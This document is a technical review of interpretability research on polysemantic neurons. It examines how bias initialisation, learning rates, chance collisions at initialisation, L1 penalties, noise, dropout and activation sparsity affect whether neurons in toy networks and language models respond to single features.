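| Input width | Typical input to a neuron | Share firing with a shift of −1 | Shift equal to 4.9 times the typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (toy network) | 0.20 | below 0.01% | −1.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.91 | 13% | −4.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.28 | 22% | −6.3 |
| 8,192 | 1.81 | 29% | −8.9 |

Copying the value −1 into a language model would therefore leave many neurons active from the first step. It might still have some effect, since the toy cutoff of 0.125 is only about 0.6 times the typical input, and the magnitude of −1 relative to the typical input is around or above that ratio at all three larger widths. But a negative result with −1 would be weak evidence against transfer. Experimenters should set the shift relative to each layer's measured inputs.

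Normalisation also makes a fixed threshold less dependable later in training. In the toy network, a feature of strength 0.9 contributes the same amount whatever else is active. RMSNorm fixes the total length of the vector, so each feature's share shrinks as more features become active. If the number of equally strong, non-overlapping features rises from 16 to 64, each one's strength halves. A threshold could then block a feature in a complicated sentence after letting it through in a simple one.

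Some models, such as the one described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), also normalise the output of each layer. If only a few neurons in a layer fire, its output is very small, and the second normalisation would scale it up. The layer would then add a full-sized but nearly random vector to the residual stream when the intervention requires its contribution to be small.

The initial stall in training would also be different in a transformer. When all neurons in the toy network are inactive, the network can't learn. A transformer with inactive MLP neurons can still learn through its attention layers and embeddings, because the residual stream bypasses the MLPs. By the time the neurons start activating, the rest of the model will have learned to predict without them. This might make the neurons more monosemantic or less, and the toy experiments provide no evidence either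 way.

Low numerical precision could be another obstacle. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super mostly with 4-bit numbers and saw the weights of some neurons shrink toward zero. By the end of training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7 percent of the parameters. On the smaller Nano model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit training, apparently because it rounded very small values to zero. Neurons that start out silent and then receive only very small gradients could stay silent for the same reason.

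### The closest language-model experiment

No published language-model run appears to start MLP biases at negative values and then let them decay, although informal attempts may exist. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment in *ReLU Strikes Back*. They wanted to make language models faster, and they looked for ways to produce more zeros because a neuron whose output is zero needs no further computation.

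One experiment used Llama, an open model with gated neurons, and replaced the SiLU in its gate with ReLU(*x* − 1), a ReLU with a fixed bias of −1. The researchers chose this shift after inspecting the model's gate inputs. It would set about 95 percent of them to zero, compared with about 65 percent for a plain ReLU. The model with the shifted ReLU did worse at first than the one with the plain ReLU, but the gap narrowed with further training, and the two ended up about equally accurate.

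This shows that a language model can tolerate a strong negative threshold, even with gated neurons. It provides little evidence about polysemanticity, because Mirzadeh and colleagues measured speed and accuracy and did not examine what the neurons respond to. They also made the change after the original training, when the neurons had already taken on their features, whereas the toy intervention is supposed to work by changing which features a neuron takes on. In their earlier experiments with a plain ReLU, the distribution of neuron inputs hardly changed during the further training, which suggests that the neurons kept detecting much the same things.

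Another of their measurements suggests that negative starting biases might add less in a language model than in the toy network. In OPT, an older family of language models that uses ReLU, more than 90 percent of neuron outputs were zero in every layer of the model they examined, so ordinary training had already produced neurons that seldom fire. If OPT's neurons are still largely polysemantic, as one would expect of a language model, rare firing is not enough to make them monosemantic.

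### Learning rates with warm-up and decay

The learning-rate result needs no bias terms, so it may transfer more easily. The meaning of "high learning rate" is less clear in a language model, where the rate changes during training. In the 20-trillion-token run that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes, the rate rose to a peak of 0.00025 over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed there, and then fell to one hundredth of the peak over the last 5 trillion.

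If the number of monosemantic neurons depends on which minimum the network enters early on, the warm-up could matter more than the peak learning rate. The warm-up took up only 1 percent of that run, but that was 200 billion tokens, enough for a model to learn a lot, and some features may settle into polysemantic neurons while the rate is still low. If high rates work by continually moving neurons out of polysemantic arrangements, the length of the plateau should matter more. The toy runs used cosine decay and compared different overall learning rates, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

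The learning rates are not comparable either. Jermyn and colleagues used the LAMB optimizer, which scales each update to the size of the weights it changes, so at a rate of 0.03 each step changes a weight matrix by about 3 percent of its norm. The OLMo-type model uses AdamW, which changes each weight by an amount on the order of the learning rate, whatever the weight's size.

There may also be little room to raise the learning rate. Developers usually try several rates and keep the one with the lowest loss, and much higher ones can make training unstable. For its models with 400 million parameters, *DepthBench* tried four rates between 0.0005 and 0.005 for most designs. In the toy network, every rate led to almost the same loss, but in a language model the cleaner network might well predict worse. Still, an easy first test would be to score neurons from each model in such a sweep for polysemanticity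 and compare checkpoints with equal loss.

### What a direct test would have to control

A small OPT-type model is the obvious starting point for testing the bias intervention because it has both ReLU neurons and bias terms. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and found that ReLU, GeLU and SiLU performed about equally well, so using ReLU shouldn't distort the comparison much. If the experimenter uses a bias-free design instead, the ordinary model needs added biases too, because otherwise a difference could come simply from having biases.

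The ordinary model should start with its biases at zero and have the same bias decay for the first half of training. A third model could keep its MLP layers switched off until the shifted model's neurons begin to fire, then train them from a normal start. This would show whether any improvement comes from the negative biases or just from the MLP layers starting late.

Weight decay could also shrink a silent neuron's weights. Language model training usually applies decay to all weight matrices at each step, and a silent neuron gets no gradient to counter it. The experimenter could exempt MLP weights from decay during the silent phase, in both models.

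In AdamW, weight decay shrinks a parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the decay setting times the learning rate. One *SiameseNorm* run used a peak learning rate of 0.002 and a decay setting of 0.1. If those values applied to the biases, a shift of −4.4 would take about 8,000 steps at the peak rate to shrink to 0.91, the size of a typical input. That is about 8 billion tokens at that model's batch size. Doubling the learning rate would halve the time. Raising the learning rate to get cleaner neurons would therefore also speed up the decay, and decay made the toy networks less monosemantic on the absolute-value task. The test should therefore vary the learning rate and the speed of decay separately.

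The evaluation should separate neurons that never fire from monosemantic ones, since too large a bias shift may just leave part of the layer unused. Raters should also see weak activations, because a negative bias removes many of them whether or not the neuron has become more specialised. The evaluation should report results for early layers separately, since negative biases there may support the compound-word neurons described above.

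## Chance collisions at initialisation, and the effects of L1 penalties and noise

Random starting weights also affect which features a neuron takes on. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated incidental polysemanticity in a toy model simple enough for researchers to predict how often two features end up on one neuron by chance.

### Counting the collisions

The network has *n* features and *m* hidden neurons, with *m* ≥ *n*. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The encoding of feature *i*, *W*ᵢ, is a list of *m* weights that give the feature's effect on each hidden neuron. The network uses the same weights to read the features back, so its output is ReLU(*WW*ᵀ*x*), where *x* is the input. It has no biases. The only ReLU is on the output, so hidden neurons can take negative values. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

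The output is exactly right if every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive inner product. One solution gives each feature its own neuron. In another, dogs set a neuron to +1 and airplanes set the same neuron to −1. When the input is a dog, the output for airplanes is −1 before the ReLU, and the ReLU changes it to zero, the correct answer. Both solutions have the same loss, so the training objective does not favour the monosemantic one.

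At the start of training, each feature has one neuron on which its weight is largest. The weights are random, so this neuron is equally likely to be any of the *m* neurons, and two given features collide on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. The *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is *n*(*n* − 1)/2*m*, or about *n*²/2*m*. In half of these collisions the two weights have opposite signs, and only those pairs can share the neuron permanently. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about *n*²/4*m*.

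With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features and about 32 collisions, of which about 16 should end in a shared neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary write-up by the same group, reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, as predicted, and the constant of 1/4 seemed fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest.

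The agreement at 256 neurons is a little surprising, because the formula counts pairs of features rather than neurons. If 256 features chose among 256 neurons at random, only about 40 neurons would receive features of both signs. To reach 64, some features would have to lose their first neuron during training and move to another that is already in use. At 1,024 neurons the difference is small, with about 14 neurons receiving features of both signs where the formula gives 16.

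Sixteen shared neurons hold 32 of the 256 features, while 784 neurons represent nothing. These unused neurons show that features in the toy model share by chance, not because neurons are scarce. Shi and colleagues define a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, as ‖*w*ᵢ‖⁴ divided by the sum of the squared inner products of *w*ᵢ with all feature directions, including its own. A feature with its own neuron has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite-sign pair has 1/2. The total here is 224 + 16 = 240, far below the 1,024 available. Computing this total for a language model would require its full list of features. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether anyone can tell the two causes apart from the final state of a trained model alone.

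The score that Jermyn and colleagues used would miss these neurons because it ignores negative responses. A neuron with responses of +1 to dogs and −1 to airplanes gets a perfect score of 1. Anyone studying such collisions needs to score absolute values instead.

### How an L1 penalty picks one neuron

The collision count assumes that each feature ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start. The L1 penalty is what makes this happen. If the other features and a constant factor are left out, the size of feature *i*'s weight on neuron *k* changes at the rate

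d|*W*ᵢₖ|/d*t* = (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)|*W*ᵢₖ| − λ

The first term comes from the reconstruction error. It lengthens an encoding shorter than 1 and increases large weights faster than small ones. The second term comes from the penalty and subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero.

Suppose λ is 0.001. When the squared length of the encoding is 0.81, the threshold is about 0.005, well below the typical starting weight of 0.03 in a layer of 1,024 neurons. When the squared length reaches 0.98, the threshold is 0.05, so a weight of 0.06 still grows while one of 0.04 disappears. The threshold keeps rising until only one weight remains, with a value close to 1 or −1. The gap between any two surviving weights grows throughout, so the last one remaining is always the one that started largest, however small its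 initial lead.

The number of surviving weights falls roughly as 1/(λ*t*)² and reaches one after a time of about 1/λ. A weaker penalty therefore takes longer to select the neuron but selects the same one, at least while other features have no influence.

When another feature's encoding has a positive inner product with *W*ᵢ, the two encodings push each other away. *Incidental polysemanticity* argues that this interference is weak at first if there are at least as many neurons as features, but it is not negligible in the example. If encodings start with length 0.9, as in the paper's simulation, the 255 other features shorten an encoding with a strength of about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the term that lengthens it. The interference then shrinks the positive inner products exponentially.

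Interference matters again once two encodings share only one neuron. If their weights on it have opposite signs, the output ReLU zeroes the interference and both features keep the neuron. This is called a benign collision. If the signs are the same, both weights shrink, and the smaller one shrinks faster. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, the downward pushes are 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.29 and 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38, respectively. At least one of the features then loses the neuron.

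The proofs cover only how an encoding becomes sparse without interference. They assume that the starting weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation on the order of 1/√*m*, and that the penalty is weak enough not to wipe out all the weights immediately. The authors tested these predictions in a simulation with 100,000 neurons and λ = 10⁻⁵, also without interference. For the complete model, they have an informal argument and the measured counts. They have not proved how often the largest starting weight stays the largest when features compete.

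The L1 penalty on activations causes polysemanticity in this model, even though such a penalty removed superposition in the models of Elhage and colleagues and gave Jermyn and colleagues some of their most monosemantic networks. Without the penalty, the hidden layer has no preferred axes, and every neuron would typically have a nonzero weight for all 256 features. The penalty reduces this to at most two features per neuron, which brings neurons much closer to monosemantic overall but makes a few accidental overlaps permanent.

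### Do collisions survive when features occur together?

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on showing the network only one feature at a time. Dogs and airplanes, for example, never occur together in the training data, so representing both on the same neuron does no harm. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features were switched on independently, probably to zero if they were common enough and training was long enough.

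The authors replied that the assumption is fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected one neuron to win each feature in most cases anyway, but agreed that someone should measure the effect of co-occurrence. Their write-up contains no such experiment.

A short calculation partly supports both positions. If dogs and airplanes occur independently, each with probability *p*, sharing the neuron gives an expected error of 2*p*², as for any two features stored with opposite signs in one dimension. Moving one of them to an unused neuron removes this error, so the commenter is right that the best solution no longer contains shared neurons.

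However, gradient descent may not find that solution. Suppose the dog encoding moves a weight of δ onto an unused neuron while keeping its length at 1. This reduces the expected error by 2*p*²δ², but it raises the L1 penalty by about λ*p*δ, because dogs now activate two neurons. When δ is small, the increase in the penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so the gradient pushes the weight back to zero. The move lowers the loss only once δ exceeds about λ/(2*p*). For λ = 0.001 and *p* = 1/64, this is 0.03, a barrier that random variation between training batches might well overcome. For *p* = 1/10,000, the loss stays higher until the move to the new neuron is nearly complete. An L1 penalty can therefore trap rare features in a collision even when the collision raises the loss.

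This calculation assumes that a collision has already formed. Co-occurrence would also push features apart earlier, while their weights are still spread over many neurons, which could prevent some collisions. A small experiment that varies *p* would show whether it does.

Evidence from other toy models goes against the commenter's prediction. Jermyn and colleagues' networks already had several features active at a time, and making features more frequent made the networks more polysemantic. Heavily polysemantic neurons increased smoothly in number and activation strength, while monosemantic neurons became fewer and weaker. The input to that network is compressed, so more active features also cause more interference in the input before it reaches the neurons. The simpler model may therefore behave differently, but the result shows that frequent co-occurrence doesn't always reduce polysemanticity.

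Mencattini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders. In their theory, a unit becomes polysemantic when two features are likely to occur together, whether or not they are correlated, because the autoencoder must reconstruct the activations accurately with few active units. Something similar could happen under an L1 penalty on neurons, which also discourages activity, but they did not study that case.

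The commenter also asked why the L1 penalty is needed if collisions do no harm. The authors answered that without it one could rotate the hidden layer freely, so it would make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The commenter accepted this, but it means the result depends on something that gives the neurons a special status. Ordinary language-model training includes no L1 penalty on activations, although some researchers have tried adding one. The authors acknowledge that such penalties are uncommon and are not the main reason modern networks have preferred axes. They suggest repeating the study with an activation function or layer normalisation in place of the penalty.

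### Which kinds of noise have the same effect

Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Whether noise makes features settle on single neurons depends on the shape of its distribution. Suppose each hidden activation receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise that reaches a feature's output is the sum of these values, weighted by the feature's encoding. If the encoding has length 1, this sum has standard deviation σ whether the feature uses one neuron or a thousand, so the amount of noise favours neither.

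Spreading a feature over many neurons changes the shape of its noise, because a sum of many independent values is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of each value. If the noise on a neuron is always either +σ or −σ, a feature on a single neuron never has an error larger than σ, while one spread over many neurons sometimes does. The output ReLU removes errors too small to lift the output above zero, so it works better against the bounded noise on a single neuron. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning usually small but occasionally very large, spreading the feature helps instead, because averaging over many neurons makes large errors rarer.

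The table gives the expected squared error for an absent feature whose output would be −σ/2 without noise.

| Noise on each neuron | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Always +σ or −σ | 0.125σ² | 0.21σ² |
| Gaussian | 0.21σ² | 0.21σ² |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 0.25σ² | 0.21σ² |

Like an L1 penalty, bounded noise favours one neuron per feature and can fix accidental overlaps. Heavy-tailed noise favours spreading each feature across several neurons, and Gaussian noise favours neither. These differences disappear if the output would be exactly zero without noise, because every symmetric distribution then gives an error of σ²/2.

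Noise can also make sharing a neuron slightly better than not sharing it. If airplanes have their own neuron, the airplane output is pure noise when a dog is present, with an expected squared error of σ²/2. If airplanes share the dog neuron with the opposite sign, the airplane output is −1 plus noise before the ReLU, which sets it to zero unless the noise is very large. The shared neuron therefore gives a lower loss as long as the two features never occur together. This polysemanticity may still begin with a chance overlap, but removing it would increase the loss.

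Noise has a further effect in an MLP layer, because the neurons have their own activation function. A ReLU neuron whose input is zero passes on half of the noise variance. If its input is two standard deviations below zero, it passes on nearly 90 times less Gaussian noise. Training with noise therefore favours keeping neurons well below their threshold when they are not needed. Negative starting biases have a similar effect, but noise acts throughout training.

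### Dropout favours spreading

Dropout, the most familiar form of noise in language models, sets a random fraction *q* of activations to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Unlike the noise above, it affects only active neurons. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, this removes the advantage of having one neuron per feature.

With *q* = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 on a single neuron comes out as 1.11 nine times out of ten and as 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error is 0.11. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, each feature could instead have four neurons of its own, which would lower the error to 0.028. Spreading every feature evenly over all the neurons, with orthogonal encodings, would make every neuron respond to every feature, but it would give the lowest error of the three arrangements, 0.014, even including the false responses of the other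 255 features.

This calculation leaves out the L1 penalty and assumes hidden neurons without an activation function, so it cannot predict what dropout would do in an MLP layer. It still makes dropout an unlikely remedy for polysemantic neurons, because dropout might prevent two features from colliding on one neuron, but only by spreading both across many neurons.

Removing dropout would often change nothing, because recent large models are generally pretrained without it. They see most of their text about once, so they have less opportunity to overfit. Developers commonly used dropout when they trained smaller models for many passes over the same text. If dropout were a major cause of polysemantic neurons, models trained without it should have noticeably fewer of them. An experimenter could check this by training two small models that differ only in dropout and comparing how many of their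 neurons are polysemantic at equal loss.

Low-precision training adds another kind of noise by rounding activations. Floating-point rounding errors are roughly proportional to the size of the activation, so by the same reasoning they would favour spreading. The errors are far too small to matter much at 16 bits, but they could be large enough to measure at 4 bits.

### A small test of penalties, starting weights and noise

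In a blog post, an independent researcher reported testing several supposed remedies in a small network with 8 features, hidden layers of 12 neurons and 8 outputs. The features came in three groups whose members often occurred together, and the targets included products and other nonlinear combinations of the features. The researcher compared random with orthogonal starting weights, bounded with heavy-tailed noise, L1 with L2 penalties, and ReLU with GeLU, using 10 random seeds for each of 8 combinations.

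The headline result was that L2 gave 17.9 percent less interference than L1, but the L1 run used ReLU and the L2 run used GeLU. Only one pair of runs differed in the penalty alone. The other factors can also be isolated by comparing pairs of runs, except for GeLU.

| Only change between the two runs | Other settings | Interference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | random start, heavy-tailed noise, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.35 | −8.3% |
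| Random to orthogonal start | bounded noise, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 8.11 | −6.8% |
| Random to orthogonal start | heavy-tailed noise, L1, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.30 | −8.9% |
| Random to orthogonal start | bounded noise, L2, GeLU | 7.14 to 6.49 | −9.1% |
| Bounded to heavy-tailed noise | random start, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 9.11 | +4.7% |
| Bounded to heavy-tailed noise | orthogonal start, L1, ReLU | 8.11 to 8.30 | +2.3% |
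| Bounded to heavy-tailed noise | orthogonal start, L2, GeLU | 6.49 to 6.37 | −1.8% |

These effects are small compared with the variation between seeds. The baseline had a standard deviation of 1.45, and if the other runs varied as much, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.65. No single change in the table is much larger than one standard error. Orthogonal starting weights helped in all three comparisons, which is mild evidence of a real effect. Heavy-tailed noise did not clearly help or hurt.

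The researcher trained a 16-unit sparse autoencoder on the network and computed how much the units' directions overlapped, giving more weight to important features. This overlap is not a measure of polysemantic neurons. The unweighted average overlap ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the eight combinations. Sixteen random directions in 12 dimensions would average about 0.24, so even the best network did no better than chance on this measure.

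Both penalties applied to the network's weights, whereas the theory of Lecomte and colleagues concerns a penalty on activations. In their model, penalising weights is equivalent to penalising activations because each input contains a single feature, but this does not hold in general. In the one clean comparison, the L2 network had a much lower error on unseen data than the L1 network (0.0058 against 0.0152). The L1 penalty may have been too strong, and the researcher left testing other strengths to later work.

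The researcher says that the findings have not been tested on language models. Even if they held there, following most of the advice would change little, because language-model training usually includes L2 weight decay rather than an L1 penalty on weights, and smooth activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU are already common.

Orthogonal starting weights are the exception, but they probably would not prevent collisions in a large layer. Two orthogonal encodings can still have their largest weights on the same neuron: (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5, 0.5) are orthogonal, yet the first weight is the largest in magnitude in both. In a layer with thousands of neurons, random encodings are already almost orthogonal, so making them exactly orthogonal hardly changes which neuron has the largest weight for each feature. To rule out collisions, an experimenter would have to assign each feature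 its own neuron from the start, which is impossible when nobody knows the features.

### What chance could explain in a language model

The theory of incidental polysemanticity assumes at least one neuron per feature, and no one has shown that a language-model layer satisfies this. If the 4,096 directions that Bricken and colleagues used to describe a layer of 512 neurons were all real features, there would be eight features per neuron, but the toy model allows at most two, one for each sign. Features would then have to share neurons, and the random starting weights would only influence which features shared a neuron.

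A single MLP layer may use its neurons for far fewer features than the whole model represents. If a layer with 8,192 neurons handled only 2,000 features, the formula would predict about 120 polysemantic neurons, or 1.5 percent of the layer. The predicted share peaks at a quarter, when there are as many features as neurons, with two features on each shared neuron. That seems too little for language models, where monosemantic neurons are rare and some neurons respond to more than two unrelated kinds of text. Chance collisions of the kind in the toy model can therefore explain at most part of the polysemanticity in language models.

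Chance collisions also don't explain most of the polysemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found at low learning rates, which responded to far more than two features. Adding neurons to the collision model reduces the number of features that share a neuron, and most of the extra neurons stay unused. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature.

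Another obstacle is that two features can share a neuron by using opposite signs only if the neuron can output both. A ReLU neuron in an MLP layer cannot output a negative value, so it cannot represent dogs as +1 and airplanes as −1. GeLU allows only slightly negative values. A SwiGLU neuron can output large values of either sign, so this kind of sharing is possible in many current models. *Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests that context could distinguish features that share a neuron. If a neuron responds to both a programming term and a cooking term, later layers can use other information in the residual stream to determine which one is present.

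One way to test whether features share neurons by chance is to compare separately trained models. In the toy model with 1,024 neurons, two features that share a neuron in one network have a probability of about 1 in 2,000 of sharing one in a second network. Overlaps that reappear regularly must therefore have another cause. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such regularities in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that interfered with each other despite having unrelated meanings, and measured how interventions changed the models' next-token predictions. Interventions based on patterns common to both models also had predictable effects on larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is not purely random.

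This is good evidence that chance is not the only cause, but we can learn little from it about how much chance contributes. The transferred interventions came from patterns that the two small models shared, so they cannot show what share of all overlaps is common to both. The study also concerns sparse-autoencoder features, which may overlap without sharing a particular neuron. Features that people see as unrelated may still have word forms or typical contexts in common. When Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, few neurons had counterparts across models, which suggests that starting weights strongly influence what individual neurons do. But a shortage of neurons could also lead to different overlaps in each model, because there are many ways to fit more features than neurons into one layer.

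*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a repair that could also serve as a test. The experimenter copies a polysemantic neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that their combined output is unchanged, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training. If the original neuron represented both dogs and airplanes, one copy may then come to represent dogs and the other airplanes. In the toy model, if each feature were equally likely to end up in either copy, independently of the other feature, one round would separate about half of the colliding pairs, and four rounds would reduce sixteen shared neurons to about one.

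The paper offers this only as an idea, but an experimenter could start from a trained language model, which would take much less compute than pretraining one. The change in loss would also give some information about the cause of the overlap. If two features share a neuron by chance and the sharing does not raise the loss, separating them should leave the loss nearly unchanged, whereas extra neurons should lower it if the layer had too few. However, a language model trained without an L1 penalty may have nothing that pushes the copies apart when the overlap does not raise the loss, so copies that stayed polysemantic would not show that the overlap was necessary.

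## Penalties on activations and weights in language models

An L1 penalty on activations would push a language model toward representing features with single neurons, a pressure that ordinary training lacks. Jermyn and colleagues tried one in their toy network, as the standard alternative to negative starting biases. Their best penalised network had about as many monosemantic neurons as the network with negative starting biases, at a similar or slightly higher loss. The network performed worse at the task when the penalty was too strong, and more of its neurons stayed polysemantic when the penalty was too weak. They think an experimenter could use both methods in one model, since the biases change which minimum training reaches and the penalty changes the loss to favour solutions with less activity.

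Penalising activations can make a neuron more monosemantic but makes the network's output less accurate. If a neuron with activation *h* adds *vh* to an output whose correct value is *f*, minimising (*f* − *vh*)² + λ*h* gives *vh* = *f* − λ/(2*v*). With *v* = 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers every response by 0.05 and removes responses of 0.05 or less. A neuron's responses of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would become 0.85, 0 and 0, raising its monosemanticity score from 0.9 to 1. However, the network would underestimate every feature and lose the weakest signals.

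The penalty also favours features that line up with neurons. In the earlier example with French and dogs, a French text gives activations of 1 and 0 if the features line up with the two neurons, and 0.71 and 0.71 if they are rotated by 45 degrees. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. The squares add up to 1 in both, so a penalty on squared activations would be the same for both arrangements.

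A network can partly offset an L1 penalty on activations by rescaling its weights. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty on that neuron. The collision model of Lecomte and colleagues rules this out because it uses the same weights in both directions. In a language model, weight decay limits the rescaling because it penalizes large outgoing weights. The effect of a given penalty coefficient therefore depends on the weight decay, so it makes more sense to compare experiments by the sparsity and loss they reach than by their coefficients.

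### Language models with sparse activations

Most researchers who penalise activations in language models are trying to make the models faster. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters from scratch, using gated neurons with a ReLU in the gate. To the usual loss they added a penalty proportional to the average absolute activation over all layers, tokens and neurons.

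They tried eight coefficients on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 5,632 neurons per layer. Without a penalty, 911 neurons per layer were active on an average token, so 84 percent of activations were already zero. At the coefficient they recommend, 2 × 10⁻⁵, fewer than 30 were active. At the largest coefficient, 10⁻⁴, the average was below one, although a few tokens still activated several hundred neurons. Performance began to suffer once fewer than about 0.5 percent of neurons (28 per layer) were active.

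With penalty coefficients up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on seven reasoning tasks hardly changed and the loss rose by at most 2 percent. Cetin and colleagues call this increase negligible, which is fair for their purpose but less so for comparing models at matched loss. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which Cetin and colleagues followed in choosing the amount of training text, cutting a model by a third, from 1.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, also raises the loss by about 2 percent if the training text stays the same.

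Other models reach high sparsity without any such penalty. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of zero activations in two models whose neurons square the output of a ReLU. In the smaller model, this share rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model that mixes attention with other kinds of layers, it averaged 93 percent.

| Model | L1 penalty on activations | Share of activations at zero | Task accuracy without and with the penalty |
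|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, Cetin and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% | 40.4% and 40.4% |
| 1.5 billion, Cetin and colleagues | none | 84% | not applicable |
| 1.5 billion, Cetin and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99% | 46.4% and 46.2% |
| 2 billion, Cetin and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.6% | 49.1% and 48.8% |
| 162 million, *BitSparse* | none reported | 82% | not applicable |
| 8 billion, *BitSparse* | none reported | 93% | not applicable |

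Smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GeLU rarely give exact zeros. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many activations in such models are still small enough to ignore, again without a penalty during training.

The L1 penalty's success also seems to depend on the activation function. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), an L1 term alone produced little sparsity and harmed performance more than the same penalty combined with a separate conversion phase after pretraining. Adding the term during pretraining with SiLU lowered the sparsity that the conversion reached. SiLU probably partly explains why these results differ from those of Cetin and colleagues. It outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, so a penalty can make its activations small but has no flat region to push them into.

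### Sparse firing and single meanings

In the 2-billion-parameter model, 24 of 5,632 neurons are active on an average token, so a typical neuron fires on about one token in 235. It could be detecting a single feature that occurs that often, or ten unrelated features that each occur in one token in 2,350.

The best evidence that sparsity is not enough to prevent polysemanticity comes from Bricken and colleagues' models in which only one neuron is active at a time, since individual neurons could still be polysemantic. An L1 penalty can also make polysemanticity persist when features share a neuron by chance, as in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. Such chance sharing is also possible in Cetin and colleagues' gated neurons because they can output both positive and negative values.

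The penalty favours combining features that often occur together. If two features of strength 1 each have their own neuron, an input with both incurs a penalty of 2. A third neuron whose outgoing weights point along the sum of the two feature directions could produce the same output with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, if the directions are at right angles and all outgoing weight vectors have length 1. For French texts about dogs, the penalty would therefore be lower with one neuron for the combination than with separate neurons for French and for dogs. Whether the combined neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the list of features, but it does not meet the goal of one neuron per simple concept.

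Cetin and colleagues examined how the number of active neurons varies across tokens. Parts of web links and contractions such as "doesn", whose next token is easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, as did the first tokens of a text. These results are evidence of how much of a layer each token uses, but not of whether the neurons active on "Vermont" also respond to something unrelated.

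These models are still the closest thing to a direct test of any toy intervention discussed so far. They received the penalty from the start of training, as the toy network did, and the series at 1.5 billion parameters varies the penalty's strength while keeping the other training settings fixed. But nobody seems to have counted the monosemantic neurons in these models. An experimenter could do so by having people rate neurons from several of them, with positive and negative activations shown separately.

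A strong penalty can leave some neurons permanently silent. Cetin and colleagues report preliminary evidence that countering this improves very sparse models. As with negative starting biases, the count should exclude silent neurons. The penalty can also raise the loss slightly, so the penalized model should be compared with an earlier checkpoint or a smaller ordinary model.

### Decorrelation in preference training

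Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, designed a penalty specifically to promote monosemanticity. They added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a late stage of training that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely, relative to the other, than it was in the original model.

The extra term is ‖*zz*ᵀ − *I*‖², where *z* holds normalised activations and *I* is the identity matrix. It is smallest when the activations for different inputs are at right angles. The researchers applied it to one layer at a time, with a weight of 0.0001, in three Llama-family models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers met the criteria of three datasets, which cover toxicity, the reframing of negative thoughts, and sycophancy. The table gives the average percentage of acceptable answers over the three datasets.

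| Model | DPO alone | With an L1 penalty | With the decorrelation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

The decorrelation term raised the average for all three models, while the L1 penalty raised it for two. The gains depended strongly on which layer received the term. Middle layers worked best for toxicity and early layers for reframing, so the choice of layer has to be tuned, which plain DPO does not require.

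Better answers do not show that the neurons became more monosemantic, and the penalty is poorly suited to making them so, because rotating all activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged. In the French-and-dog example, a French text and a text about dogs give activations at right angles whether each feature has its own neuron or both neurons respond to both features, so the penalty is zero either way. The same problem arises if *zz*ᵀ is read as comparing neurons rather than inputs, because rotating uncorrelated neurons of equal variance leaves them uncorrelated.

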